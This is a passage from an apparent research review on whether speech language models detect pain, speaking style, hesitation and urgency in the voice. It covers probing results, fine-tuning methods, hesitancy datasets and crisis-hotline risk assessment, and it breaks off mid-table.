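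The researchers then trained probes on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, using 41 speakers for training and 10 for testing. The best probe distinguished pain from no pain with 74.1% accuracy. The best accuracy for the three levels of severity was 45.0%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Accuracy was highest near the start of the audio encoder and fell steadily through the rest of the encoder and the language model. Accuracy on the spoken ratings rose to almost 100% within the encoder and stayed there. Kimi-Audio showed the same pattern.

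The 74.1% comes from the first of the encoder's 32 blocks, where the model has hardly begun to process the sound. The probe was a small neural network that could follow changes over time. A simple linear probe on the same block scored 68.8%, only slightly better than the classifier that used no language model. So the 74.1% mainly shows that the recordings contained signs of pain and that the encoder had not yet removed them. We learn more about the model from the decline in later layers.

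Li, Dong and Vesal also measured how well each layer preserved individual features of the sound. Loudness and average pitch were easy to recover from early layers and harder to recover from later ones. Changes in pitch over time were hard to recover from any layer. This could matter for detecting hesitation, since a hesitant "yes" may be marked by rising pitch.

Some information did survive to the end. The final layers of Qwen2.5-Omni still allowed a simple formula to account for about half of the variation in average pitch. Yet when the researchers played the model two versions of a clip and asked which had the higher pitch, it was right only 60% of the time, which is not reliably better than guessing. The versions were 16 semitones apart, more than an octave, and human listeners were always right. (The model may also have had trouble keeping two clips apart, which the researchers did not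 test separately.)

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored far better on these pairs, with 100% for pitch and 96% for loudness. Li, Dong and Vesal conclude that the strongest models perceive the signs of pain but don't use them. The test doesn't fully support this conclusion, because they deliberately exaggerated the contrasts. The two versions differed by about 16 standard deviations of a speaker's normal variation in pitch, and by 31 in loudness. Even loudness, one of the features most closely related to pain, correlated at only 0.41 with a speaker's ratings, so the natural differences were probably around one standard deviation. A model that detects the exaggerated differences could easily miss natural ones.

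In the last experiment, the researchers measured eight features of each clip and put the values into the prompt with explanations. This raised accuracy in the paired test by up to 32 points, from 49.5% to 81.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview when it also had the transcript. All six models that could work without audio did better with the measurements alone than with the measurements and the recordings together. The language models could therefore judge pain from a description of the voice, and the audio seems to have interfered.

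This remedy has limits. The measurements made almost no difference when the model judged a single clip, probably because a loudness value means little without the speaker's usual loudness for comparison. The researchers had also chosen which features to measure based on how well they correlated with pain in recordings from the same experiment. When they tried a similar method on the neutral sentences from LISTEN, with a neutral clip for reference, Qwen3-Omni's accuracy at naming emotions rose from 28.8% to 35.9%, while Qwen2.5-Omni's fell by about one percentage point.

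### Speaking style from the encoder to the answer

Pain is subtle, so a model might better preserve more obvious features of delivery. Koduru and colleagues used recordings in which four speakers read the same sentences in seven styles: default, enunciated, happy, sad, confused, laughing and whispered. They trained probes to identify the style at each stage of the models and asked the models to describe the tone. The table shows the results as percentages. The chance level for the probes is 14.3%.

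| Model | Best encoder layer | Projector output | Language model, start | Language model, end | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 82.0 | 78.5 | 78.5 | 78.7 | 19.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 85.3 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 73.6 | 53.7 |
| Chroma-4B | 85.3 | – | 57.2 | 59.5 | 22.6 |

How much style information a model retains is a poor predictor of how much it uses. Qwen2-Audio kept nearly all of the information to its last layer but used almost none of it. It recognised only 1.2% of whispers, though almost anyone can recognise one. Qwen2.5-Omni lost more of the information before its last layer but recognised 94% of whispers.

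The table overstates the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's. The probe could choose only from the seven labels, while the model answered in its own words and software sorted the reply by keyword. Qwen2.5-Omni sometimes called sad speech "sleepy", which counted as wrong although it suggests that the model had detected the low energy. The prompt also asked what the person was saying before asking about the tone, which may have biased the answer toward the words. These problems can't explain Qwen2-Audio's failure on whispers, since the prompt listed "whispering" as a possible answer.

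The "confused" style is probably the closest of the seven to hesitation. None of the three models recognised it even 6% of the time.

It is harder to say where Chroma loses the style. Its probe results come from the part of the model that prepares speech output, where accuracy recovered to 79.9% partway through before falling again. Koduru and colleagues did not train probes on the 36-layer language model between the encoder and that part. They inferred that style had collapsed there because the vectors for different styles were almost identical by a measure of geometric similarity. This inference is unsafe because, in their own results for Whisper's encoder, the vectors were also nearly identical between styles, yet a probe still identified the style more than 80% of the time.

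To measure whether the answers followed the words or the voice, Koduru and colleagues calculated a leakage ratio:

leakage = NMI(answer, words) / [NMI(answer, words) + NMI(answer, style)]

NMI is normalised mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing helps predict another. The ratio is near 1 when the answers depended on the sentence and near 0 when they depended on the speaking style. Qwen2-Audio scored 0.977, Chroma 0.844 and Qwen2.5-Omni 0.272. Chroma labelled "Go to hell!" as "angry" in all seven styles, including when the speaker laughed.

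The ratio is biased towards the words because there were many sentences and only seven styles. When the researchers grouped the sentences into seven clusters to correct for this, the ratios fell to 0.787, 0.318 and 0.020. The order stayed the same, but Chroma's answers now seemed to follow the voice more than the words. Chroma's place in their division of models into "content driven" and "acoustic driven" is therefore uncertain.

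They attribute Qwen2.5-Omni's advantage to its training to generate speech as well as text. But Qwen2.5-Omni is also a newer model with a different projector, and its training probably differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The advantage also doesn't hold on VoxParadox, where Qwen2.5-Omni matched the voice in 8.0% of its answers, compared with 14.9% for Qwen2-Audio. A model can follow the voice when the words don't indicate a tone, but still follow the words when they explicitly contradict the voice.

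### Information that fades and information that goes unused

Developers have to change what the encoder passes on if vocal information fades before it reaches the language model, as mostly happens with pain in Qwen2.5-Omni. If the information arrives but goes unused, as clearly happens with whispers in Qwen2-Audio, they can keep the encoder as it is and train the language model differently.

Pang and colleagues found both problems in Audio Flamingo 3. They trained probes for each of VoxParadox's ten tasks on every second layer. Across the tasks, the probes were much more accurate than the model's own answers. For pitch, loudness, speed and vocal range, probes on some early or middle layers of the encoder were more accurate than those on its final layer, whose output the language model receives. Probe accuracy often dropped again where the encoder meets the language model. The speaker's identity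 became easier for probes to detect in the deeper layers of the language model, but the model still usually answered questions about it wrongly.

These probes could learn some of the correct answers in VoxParadox from the words alone. In the gender task, a speaker who claims to be female is always male, and the reverse, so a probe could simply choose the opposite of the claim. The emotion task has the same weakness, since it pairs happy with sad and angry with neutral. Pang and colleagues don't discuss this, but they repeated the experiment on tasks built from VoxCeleb2, a collection of natural speech by celebrities, and both patterns appeared again. Those speakers don't make systematically false claims about themselves, so the shortcut can't be the whole explanation.

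Training on transcription seems to cause the loss of vocal information in the deeper encoder layers. Pang and colleagues found this loss in the Whisper-based encoders of Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2-Audio, but not in CLAP, an encoder that learns to match recordings with their written descriptions. Audio Flamingo 2, which uses an encoder of that kind, had the highest score of the twelve models on VoxParadox. But none of its answers on the emotion task matched the voice, so a better encoder evidently doesn't ensure that a model recognizes emotion from the voice.

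Studies disagree about how far into a model vocal information survives, even when they test the same model. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, probed Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio for the speaker's age, gender and emotion. Accuracy was high in the first seven layers of the language model, dropped at the eighth and eventually fell almost to chance. Probes for what the speaker wanted became much more accurate at the eighth layer. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the loss of vocal information conflicts with Koduru and colleagues' finding that style was still 74% readable at the last layer.

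The cues may account for some of the difference, because a whisper or a laugh changes the sound more than most emotions do. The probes differed too. Yang and colleagues used only 100 clips for each label, and a probe with thousands of inputs, trained on so few examples, can easily miss information that is there. Until someone applies the same probes to both sets of recordings, we can't assume that a claim that tone disappears at a particular layer is true of the model in general.

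Yang and colleagues also compared the model's internal states without training a probe. They recorded requests that are riskier for children, such as how to repair a broken lamp, in a child's voice and an adult's voice. In other recordings, the same voice began by saying either "I'm six years old" or "I'm thirty years old". The model's internal states diverged in the middle layers when the stated age differed, but became more alike in those layers when only the voice differed. This suggests that the model disregarded the voice when interpreting a request.

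### Training on more of the encoder's layers

Pang and colleagues tried to address both problems with a layer mixer, which gives the language model information from several encoder layers instead of only the last. It works as follows:

1. A small text model reads the question and turns it into a vector.
2. A small network converts that vector into five weights that add up to 1, one each for encoder layers 5, 15, 25, 30 and the final layer.
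3. A separate projector converts each layer's output into the language model's format.
4. The mixer multiplies each converted output by its weight and adds the five together. The language model receives the result in place of the usual audio vectors.

For a question about pitch, the mixer might give layer 5 a weight of 0.6 and each other layer 0.1. For a question about the words, it could rely more on the final layer.

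Training had three stages, all of which left the encoder unchanged. The researchers first trained the mixer and projectors while the language model stayed fixed. They then trained the language model to answer questions using the mixed audio. Finally, they applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. For each pair, the training minimises

loss = −log σ(βs)

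where s = log[π(right) / π(wrong)] − log[π₀(right) / π₀(wrong)]

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this stage, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β was set to 0.1. The model reduces its loss by favouring the right answer over the wrong one more strongly than the frozen copy does. Suppose the copy gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 and the wrong one 0.6. At the start the two models agree, so s is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training swaps the two probabilities, s rises to 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.63.

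Pang and colleagues describe this stage as teaching the model to prefer what it hears over what the words imply. The data only loosely fit this description, because they picked the wrong answer in each pair at random from the remaining options, so it was not necessarily the answer the words suggested.

The next table shows the results as percentages. MMSU is a separate test of spoken-language understanding, and the scores are for its paralinguistic questions.

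| Version | VoxParadox, all tasks | VoxParadox, emotion | MMSU, paralinguistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 17.40 | 24.5 | 37.74 |
| Fine-tuned without mixer | 34.80 | 36.5 | 44.76 |
| Fine-tuned without mixer, plus DPO | 40.30 | 37.5 | 45.58 |
| Fine-tuned with mixer | 60.00 | 55.5 | 54.06 |
| Fine-tuned with mixer, plus DPO | 65.20 | 65.5 | 54.78 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 14.85 | 14.0 | 34.37 |
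| Fine-tuned without mixer | 45.70 | 61.0 | 49.41 |
| Fine-tuned with mixer | 68.65 | 78.5 | 65.18 |
| Fine-tuned with mixer, plus DPO | 72.30 | 77.5 | 63.26 |

These steps help distinguish vocal information lost in the encoder from information the language model receives but doesn't use. Fine-tuning without the mixer doubled Audio Flamingo 3's score on VoxParadox although the encoder's output had not changed, so the model had not been using information it already received. Adding the mixer brought another 25 points, which suggests that the final encoder layer had also lost a good deal of information. Passing on two earlier layers without training the language model raised the score only to 19.75%, or to 20.80% when the researchers increased the influence of one of them.

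DPO contributed much less than the mixer. It added 5.2 points to Audio Flamingo 3's score on VoxParadox but under one point on MMSU, and it slightly lowered Qwen2-Audio's MMSU score.

Koduru and colleagues had less success with a smaller change. They retrained only Qwen2-Audio's projector, rewarding it for making style easier to identify and penalising it for preserving the words. The leakage ratio barely changed, going from 0.977 to 0.979. They conclude that style and words are too entangled for a linear projector to separate. But their probes could already identify style from the projector's output 78.5% of the time, so a simpler explanation is that the language model, which they did not retrain, continued to make little use of it.

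The rise from 17.40% to 65.20% probably overstates how much Audio Flamingo 3's hearing improved in general. Pang and colleagues did not train on VoxParadox itself, but they made much of the training data by applying the same procedures to real speech. For example, the model was trained on 20,000 pitch comparisons in the benchmark's format, and its score on that task rose from 11.0% to 85.5%. The improvement on part of MMSU, from 37.74% to 54.78%, is better evidence of a general gain and is about a third as large, but that test doesn't show how much the model relied on the words rather than the voice. The training did little harm to overall performance, since Audio Flamingo 3's score on the whole of MMSU fell by less than one point and Qwen2-Audio's rose.

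### Rewards and selective fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually teaches a model to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. *Aligning Paralinguistic Understanding and Generation in Speech LLMs via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained this way on two tasks together: classifying the sentiment of a recording and writing a reply that takes the delivery into account. The model wrote out its reasoning about the speaker's feelings before answering. The aim was to discourage it from relying on the words instead of the voice.

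They report gains of 8–12% on Expresso (the recordings Koduru and colleagues used), IEMOCAP and RAVDESS, over both conventionally trained models and the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o Audio. The comparison with conventional training is more informative about the method, because a specialised model might beat a general one for many reasons. Of the three corpora, RAVDESS provides the most convincing evidence of better hearing because its sentences are fixed, whereas a gain on IEMOCAP could come partly from better reasoning about the words. *ParaS2S* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning, with an automatic judge to score spoken replies.

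Yang and colleagues fine-tuned only the first 15 of the 28 layers in the language models of Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio, because their layer analysis had found most of the vocal information and the beginnings of meaning there. They also attached two temporary classifiers to the last of these layers. One predicted whether age, gender or emotion mattered to the request, and the other predicted the speaker's actual age group, gender or emotion. The total loss was the usual loss for reproducing the example reply plus half the sum of the two classifiers' losses. The added losses trained the model directly to keep vocal information, which the example replies alone might not have done.

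The training set had 4,500 short texts, each spoken in two synthetic voices that called for different replies. GPT-4.1 wrote the example replies and judged the results. A reply scored 1 if it suited the speaker, 0 if it was generic and −1 if it suited a different kind of speaker. On emotion, Qwen2.5-Omni's average score rose from 0.015 to 0.503, and Kimi-Audio's from 0.018 to 0.625. On age and gender, both models scored at least 0.94 after training.

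The averages don't show how often a trained model still responds to the wrong emotion. This can be calculated from the share of suitable replies, which Yang and colleagues also report. For Qwen2.5-Omni, suitable replies rose from 31% to 75%, but replies suited to the wrong emotion fell only from about 30% to 24%, so most of the gain came from replacing generic replies. Cheerfully congratulating someone who sounds miserable can be worse than answering neutrally, so a model that reacts to emotion but misjudges it about a quarter of the time could be less pleasant to use than one that never reacts.

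The choice of layers mattered less than the analysis might suggest. Without the temporary classifiers, Qwen2.5-Omni's emotion score was 0.460 after training the first 15 layers and 0.393 after training all 28. Kimi-Audio scored the same either way. Training only the later layers, however, failed on emotion in both models, which supports the view that these layers receive too little vocal information.

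### Natural speech and unfamiliar cues

A trained model might have learned to use the voice in general, or only the voices, cues and question formats in its training data. The evidence for general learning is strongest for new topics. Yang and colleagues tested their models on 70 requests in children's voices about activities dangerous for a child, a topic they had kept out of the training set. The share of replies that suited a child rose from 7% to 97% for Qwen2.5-Omni, and from 4% to 99% for Kimi-Audio. However, the synthetic children's voices came from the same small set as in training.

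The trained models did worse with voices they had not heard in training. On the gender task, Kimi-Audio gave suitable replies 96.5% of the time with familiar voices and 68.5% with ten new ones, while Qwen2.5-Omni fell only to 92.0%. All of this speech was synthetic, and the emotion training clips were made by a synthesiser prompted for a "very" sad or "very" happy tone. Real callers usually show emotion less clearly, so a model trained on these clips may miss ordinary sadness.

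Pang and colleagues included natural speech in their training, so their gains are more likely to carry over to real callers. Kim and colleagues tested on three corpora of acted or performed speech. None of these studies reports testing its trained model on real phone calls.

There is even less evidence about cues that a model hasn't trained on. The models that improved on emotion, age and pitch had all trained on those cues. Even training on a cue didn't always help much. After 20,000 training examples on whether a speaker's pitch rose or fell, Audio Flamingo 3's score on intonation went only from 34.0% to 47.0%. The pain recordings would make a good test of transfer, because none of these training sets had labels for pain. If Audio Flamingo 3 with the mixer could tell which of two neutral sentences a person had read with a hand in ice water, that would be good evidence that it had learned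 to use the voice more generally.

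## Evidence on hesitation and urgency

Researchers have tested hesitation and urgency far less than emotion. VoxEmo alone draws on 35 corpora of emotional speech, while the first dataset built for recognising ambivalence and hesitancy dates from 2025. No established benchmark seems to test whether speech language models can judge how hesitant or urgent a speaker sounds, although some voice-agent tests score replies to hesitant or urgent callers. The closest results come from tests designed for other purposes. In Koduru and colleagues' tests, models almost never recognised a "confused" speaking style, and models did badly on VoxParadox's intonation task. Most of the remaining evidence concerns human listeners, specialised classifiers and models that read transcripts.

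### Doubt and its outward signs

*Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (Martins, Pisaia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a speaker's doubt from its outward signs, such as silences, fillers, corrections and rising pitch. The signs are easier to label, because most people can agree that a speaker said "um", but people also produce them for reasons other than doubt. *Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (Jacka, Peña and colleagues, 2025) lists several from earlier research: a filler can give the speaker time to think, prevent an interruption, or warn the listener that an unfamiliar word or a new topic is coming.

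In *The Feeling of Another's Knowing* (1995), Susan Brennan and Maurice Williams recorded people answering general-knowledge questions and asked other people to judge from the recordings whether each speaker knew the answer. Listeners had less confidence in an answer that came late or with rising pitch. But a long delay before "I don't know" made them think the speaker probably did know, presumably because the speaker seemed to be searching for the answer.

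Brennan and Williams then edited the recordings so that the delay lasted either one second or five. The longer delay again lowered listeners' confidence in the speaker's knowledge when an answer followed, and raised it when "I don't know" followed. Both effects were stronger with a filler than with silence, and it didn't matter whether the filler was "um" or "uh". Because the effect of a pause depends on the words that follow, a model needs both the words and their timing to interpret it.

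*Recognizing Uncertainty in Speech* (Pon-Barry and Shieber, 2011) found that a classifier judged speakers' certainty better when it had measurements of the phrase that caused the doubt as well as of the whole utterance. The study's models could also predict which phrase that was. A voice agent could use such predictions to work out what a speaker is unsure about. For example, someone who hesitates over "Tuesday" in "cancel the Tuesday flight" may be sure about cancelling and unsure only about the day.

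Both studies concern doubt about facts. The caller who slowly says "yes" to a cancellation knows what she is agreeing to but may not want to agree, and it is unclear how well signs of doubt also reveal reluctance.

### A dataset of people who haven't made up their minds

González-González, Belharbi and colleagues (2025) studied reluctance in *BAH Dataset for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition in Videos for Digital Behavioural Change*. They recruited 300 people across nine Canadian provinces, who recorded themselves at home answering up to seven questions from an avatar. One question was about "something you could have done already but haven't done yet", and another was about a guilty pleasure. The rest invited neutral, positive, negative, willing or resistant answers. The dataset has 1,427 videos, averaging 27 seconds each. A little over half contain ambivalence or hesitancy, usually in passages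 of about four seconds.

The annotators used one label for ambivalence and hesitancy, because the two look alike in practice. Their codebook defines the label as mixed feelings about something, or not having fully decided whether to do it. The definition excludes hesitation over wording or how to answer the question, so an "um" from someone looking for a word shouldn't count.

The codebook lists cues in the face, body, language and audio. The audio cues are pauses, broken-off words, changes in speed or volume, a shaky voice, audible breaths, tongue clicks, laughter and stuttering. The language cues include fillers, hedges such as "I think", corrections, repetitions and excuses. Pauses were the most common audio cue, and filler sounds were the most common language cue. Rising intonation is not listed, although it strongly affected Brennan and Williams's listeners. Annotators had to judge speed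 and volume against the same person's usual speech.

In 54.1% of cases, the annotators relied on all four kinds of cue. A speech language model receives only the sound, so it will miss some of the evidence the labels are based on, as it does with IEMOCAP and MELD.

Agreement between annotators looks good but was measured on very little data. González-González and colleagues had one annotator label each video and compared all three annotators on only about ten videos. Fleiss' kappa was 0.65 for whether a video contained hesitancy and 0.41 for which frames contained it. These values can't be compared directly with the kappas for emotion, because BAH's annotators chose between only two labels and had trained together on the codebook.

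González-González and colleagues then trained classifiers to mark each frame as hesitant or not. The table shows macro-F1 and average precision. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each hesitant frame when frames are ranked by the model's confidence that they are hesitant. A random ranking would score about 0.196, the share of hesitant frames in the test set.

| Input | Macro-F1 | Average precision |
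|---|---|---|
| Audio | 0.466 | 0.224 |
| Face | 0.517 | 0.207 |
| Transcript | 0.550 | 0.252 |
| Audio and transcript | 0.559 | 0.261 |
| Face, audio and transcript | 0.550 | 0.255 |
| Always "not hesitant" | 0.446 | – |

All of these scores are low. Audio alone was only slightly better than no information, and adding audio to the transcript raised the score by about one point. The weak results from audio may be due more to the classifier than to a lack of information in the voice. Its audio input came from VGGish, a 2017 network designed to classify sounds in general, which probably captures little of a speaker's intonation.

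They also gave whole videos to a general-purpose model, Video-LLaVA. When the prompt contained no transcript and no definition, the model labeled every video "non-ambivalent" and scored a macro-F1 of 0.283. With the transcript and a short definition of ambivalence, it scored 0.634. A differently worded definition lowered the score to 0.395. Video-LLaVA received eight still frames and no audio, so this experiment shows how much the words reveal and how sensitive such tests are to the prompt, but it doesn't test whether a model can hear hesitation.

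### A recogniser that uses sound and text

In July 2026 Martins and colleagues entered a more specialised system in a public competition based on BAH. It divides each recording into overlapping five-second windows and combines general measurements of the sound with a numerical representation of the words. It weights each window and makes one decision about the whole video, so a brief hesitation can outweigh twenty seconds of fluent speech.

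The system also received 74 measurements chosen from research on doubt and mixed feelings. Eighteen describe the voice, including pauses, speech rate, loudness and whether pitch rises at the end of the window. Another 49 describe the text, including the number of hedges and whether positive and negative feelings occur together. The last seven identify the question the person was answering. The table shows results on 525 videos, 61% of which contain hesitancy, so a random ranking would have an average precision of about 0.61.

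| System | Macro-F1 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| General audio and text | 0.705 | 0.835 |
| Plus voice measurements | 0.636 | 0.744 |
| Plus text measurements | 0.698 | 0.842 |
| Plus all 74 measurements | 0.710 | 0.857 |
| Average of five such models | 0.722 | 0.875 |

Adding only the measurements designed to capture hesitation in the voice made the system worse. Martins and colleagues suggest that these measurements are unreliable in short windows and repeat information the system already has. The windows may also cut speech in the wrong places. Rising pitch signals doubt at the end of an answer, but a fixed five-second window will often end mid-sentence.

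The gain from all 74 measurements is small, and part of it may come from the seven that identify the question. BAH's designers wrote some of the questions to produce hesitancy, so a system can improve its guesses by knowing which one the person is answering. It wouldn't have that information in an ordinary phone call. Martins and colleagues also don't report a version without audio, so we can't tell how much the sound contributed. Their entry came third in the competition with a macro-F1 of 0.7455, behind two systems that also used video and scored 0.7959 and 0.7824.

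### Disfluency as an obstacle

A voice agent can also ignore hesitation as noise. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested in *VOCALBENCH-DF* whether 22 speech language models could still answer 2,300 general-knowledge questions when the speech was disfluent. They produced the questions with a speech synthesiser and added fillers, pauses, repeated sounds, false starts or background noise. A model's score is its accuracy on the altered questions divided by its accuracy on the originals, so 1.00 means the alterations did not lower its accuracy.

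Fillers and pauses had little effect, with average scores of 0.89 and 0.90. GPT-4o's audio version scored 0.99 on both. Repetition was harder, at 0.76, and most of the difficulty came from repeated sounds within words. Models scored 0.95 when whole words were repeated and 0.65 when sounds were repeated at any point in a word. This matters a great deal to people whose speech is affected by a stroke or Parkinson's disease. (Liu and colleagues contrast the models' overall average of 0.82 with a human score of 0.97, but their human raters only judged whether the meaning was still clear and didn't answer the questions.)

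As with Audio MultiChallenge, a high score doesn't show that a model notices hesitation. A program that deleted every "um" and silence before passing the question on would do very well. The pauses also carried no information about the speaker, because Liu and colleagues inserted them at random between words and kept them to 0.9 seconds or less. Ignoring pauses is right for a question about the capital of France, but not for the slow "yes" about the flight.

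### What transcripts leave out and filler counts get wrong

Many transcription systems leave out fillers because users want readable text. Whisper often omits them, and it produced the transcripts for both BAH's baselines and Martins and colleagues' system. Fillers, the most common language cue in BAH's codebook, may therefore be largely missing from the text these systems receive. Silences are also lost unless the software records when each word began and the developer passes those times to the language model.

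Language models may disregard fillers even when the transcript preserves them. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Crisis Detection*, Deng, Rao and colleagues (2025) gave language models transcripts of calls to a psychological support hotline. They used a prompt that listed filler words as an example of errors in the transcripts and told the models to disregard nonsensical phrases. Such an instruction helps with bad transcription but also encourages the model to discard signs of doubt.

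Simply restoring and counting the fillers would not work well either. Porupski, Dropuljić and Ljubešić (2026), in *Umm... With Transformers?*, used software to find filled pauses in 3,889 hours of speech by 1,561 members of four parliaments. The average rate per minute was 1.38 in Serbia, 1.82 in Croatia, 2.91 in Czechia and 3.47 in Poland. A voice agent that treated more than three fillers a minute as a sign of doubt would flag the average Polish speaker, but miss the average Serbian speaker even when they used twice as many as usual.

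Filler rates also varied among speakers within a country. Men used 47% fewer fillers than women in Croatia and 59% fewer in Serbia, but there was no reliable difference in Czechia or Poland. Earlier studies, mostly of conversation, had usually found more fillers among men. Across all four parliaments, the rate fell by about 14% with each decade of age, and opposition members used about 21% fewer fillers than members of the governing coalition. An agent with a fixed threshold for fillers would therefore judge some groups hesitant more often than others for reasons unrelated to doubt.

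The strongest pattern was within individuals. Politicians used 35% fewer fillers when they spoke one syllable per second faster than their own average. This supports the view that fillers mostly reflect how much planning the speaker is doing at that moment. It also suggests comparing a caller's speech with her own baseline, as BAH's annotators did, but an agent can't do this if the caller's hesitant "yes" is the first thing she says.

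These rates come from formal speeches, some of which were probably scripted, so they shouldn't be applied directly to phone calls or treated as properties of the four languages. Porupski and Ljubešić (2026) note in a companion paper, *Opinionated, Hesitant and Stressed*, that parliaments may differ in how much speakers read aloud, and that politicians can use fillers to keep the floor or for rhetorical effect.

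### Urgent words, urgent voices and urgent situations

Speakers can convey urgency in their words, as in "the kitchen is on fire", or in their voice. They can also use urgent words or an urgent voice when nothing serious is happening.

When a message is urgent, people talking to voice agents mainly speak faster, louder and at a higher pitch, according to a short summary of research in *Eliciting Spoken Interruptions to Inform Proactive Speech Agent Design* (2021). The experimenters usually created the urgency by raising the stakes in a game, so the speakers were never in danger. Elizabeth Hellier, Judy Edworthy and colleagues (2002) asked people to rate spoken warnings, and found that both the choice of word and the way the speaker said it changed how urgent the warning seemed.

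Urgent speech can also be quiet. *Prosody for Intuitive Robotic Interface Design* (2024) describes people guiding a robot past obstacles. When something needed immediate attention, they often spoke fast, with low intensity and a slow rise in pitch. One participant calmly told the robot to turn left, then hurriedly repeated "left" as it neared a cone. In this case, the change from calm to hurried speech was an important part of the signal.

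Speech can be high-pitched, loud and fast for reasons other than urgency. Porupski and Ljubešić found that politicians' voices tended to become higher, louder and faster as their words became more negative. A detector trained to identify urgency from those features would probably also flag an angry speech about the budget.

The following invented callers show why a system has to treat words, voice and situation separately:

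| Caller | Words | Voice | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm caller | "I can smell gas, and my husband won't wake up." | Quiet, slow and level | Life-threatening |
| Panicked caller | "Help me, right now! I can't log in to my account!" | Loud, fast and high | Minor |

A system that ranked callers by voice, or by phrases such as "help me" and "right now" in the transcript, would answer the panicked caller first. To rank them correctly, a system has to recognize that a gas leak and an unconscious person are emergencies, which a good text model can do from the transcript. In this case, a model that gave more weight to the voice would do worse.

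If the gas is affecting the calm caller too, her slow speech may be a sign of danger, even though it doesn't sound urgent. The 2022 review *Artificial Intelligence for Suicide Assessment using Audiovisual Cues* reports that depressed and suicidal patients tend to speak more slowly, at a lower pitch and with less variation in pitch. On a crisis line, a system that equates danger with a raised voice could easily rank such callers last.

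Studies of medical calls have looked for particular conditions rather than urgency in general. *Respiratory Distress Detection from Telephone Speech using Acoustic and Prosodic Features* (Rashid, Alman and colleagues, 2020) used recordings of patients talking to doctors by phone in Bangladesh. A conventional classifier detected respiratory distress from the sound of the speech with 86.4% accuracy. A transcript would lose this evidence. As with pain, though, detecting one condition doesn't show that a system can decide which caller needs help soonest.

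### What audio adds on crisis lines

Crisis hotlines have recordings of people in real distress, and trained staff who assess the danger. But a voice identifies its owner and can't be edited to hide that, so hotlines have good reason not to share their recordings. For *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem and colleagues, 2026), Lebanon's national helpline transcribed the calls on its own premises, removed names and other details, and gave the researchers only the text. Ma and colleagues mention two earlier studies, one in Australia and one in China, that classified callers' risk from the sound of their voices.

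Deng and colleagues also used only transcripts. They matched 270 high-risk calls from a hotline in Hangzhou with 270 others. Operators had recorded whether each caller was depressed, had suicidal thoughts, had a plan, and needed urgent intervention. Across 64 language models, the best F1 scores were 0.709 for depression, 0.880 for suicidal thoughts, 0.779 for a plan and 0.907 for high risk. The best models could therefore detect much of the danger from the words alone.

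Deng and colleagues suggest that the models did worst on depression partly because they couldn't hear the voice. That is plausible, but the study didn't test it. Two trained operators who also read only the transcripts did better on depression than the models, so at least some of the models' errors must have another cause.

Chiba, Luo and colleagues tested the contribution of the voice more directly in *Speech-based Psychological Crisis Assessment using LLMs* (May 2026), using 154 calls to a Chinese hotline, about 100 hours in total. Two experts had rated each call as no crisis, low crisis, or medium-to-high crisis. The researchers used a speech language model, Step-Audio-R1, to generate notes from the audio, such as "trembling voice, obvious sobbing". They inserted the notes into the transcripts and trained a text model, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict the crisis level. They trained the model five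 times, each time holding back a different fifth of the calls for testing.

| System | Macro-F1 (± standard deviation across the five tests) |
|---|---|
| Standard measurements of the caller's voice | 0.471 ± 0.062 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B trained on the audio | 0.551 ± 0.079 |
| Transcript without notes | 0.761 ± 0.088 |
| Transcript with notes on the voice | 0.802 ± 0.062 |

The notes raised macro-F1 by four points, which is less than the typical variation between the five tests. Accuracy rose from 76.4% to 80.5%, or about six more calls out of 154. The gain also may not have come from the voice, because Step-Audio-R1 had access to the words too. Its notes named emotions such as "extreme sadness and helplessness", which it could have inferred from what the caller was describing. Chiba and colleagues could check this by having a model write similar notes from the transcript alone.

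Qwen2.5-Omni scored 21 points below a text model that had only the transcript, even though the call recordings contained all the same words. The paper interprets the low score as a sign that speech language models underuse prosody, but the model's main problem on these calls was probably that it made poor use of what the callers said.

### Misses, false alarms and rare emergencies

A system that detects hesitation or urgency can miss a real case or raise a false alarm. In the flight example, a false alarm takes a few seconds of the caller's time for an extra question, while a miss may leave her paying the cancellation fee. On a crisis line, a miss can contribute to a death. Each false alarm is less serious, but it takes an operator's time away from someone else, and staff who receive too many may start to ignore them.

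These costs determine how confident a system should be before it alerts anyone. Let M be the cost of a miss, F the cost of a false alarm, and p the probability that the caller is in danger. An alert is worthwhile when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means when

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should alert an operator whenever the probability is above 1/51, or about 2%. This policy can be right even if most of the alerts are false.

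The number of false alarms also depends heavily on how rare real cases are. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is

precision = sb / [sb + f(1 − b)]

where s is the share of high-risk calls the system finds, f is the share of other calls it wrongly flags, and b is the share of all calls that are high-risk.

Ma and colleagues' best model for high-risk calls read English translations of the transcripts and found 88.9% of the high-risk calls in its 60-call test set, or 16 of 18. Its macro-F1 of 85.00 implies that it also flagged 6 of the 42 other calls. High-risk calls made up 30% of the test set, whereas in Hangzhou, Deng and colleagues' 270 high-risk calls were about 1.25% of the year's 21,527 calls. The share was somewhat higher among calls they considered eligible, since the total includes silent calls and repeat callers. The following table is illustrative and assumes that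 the Lebanese model would keep the same rates of hits and false alarms on 10,000 calls, whatever the share of high-risk callers.

| Share of calls that are high-risk | High-risk calls found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
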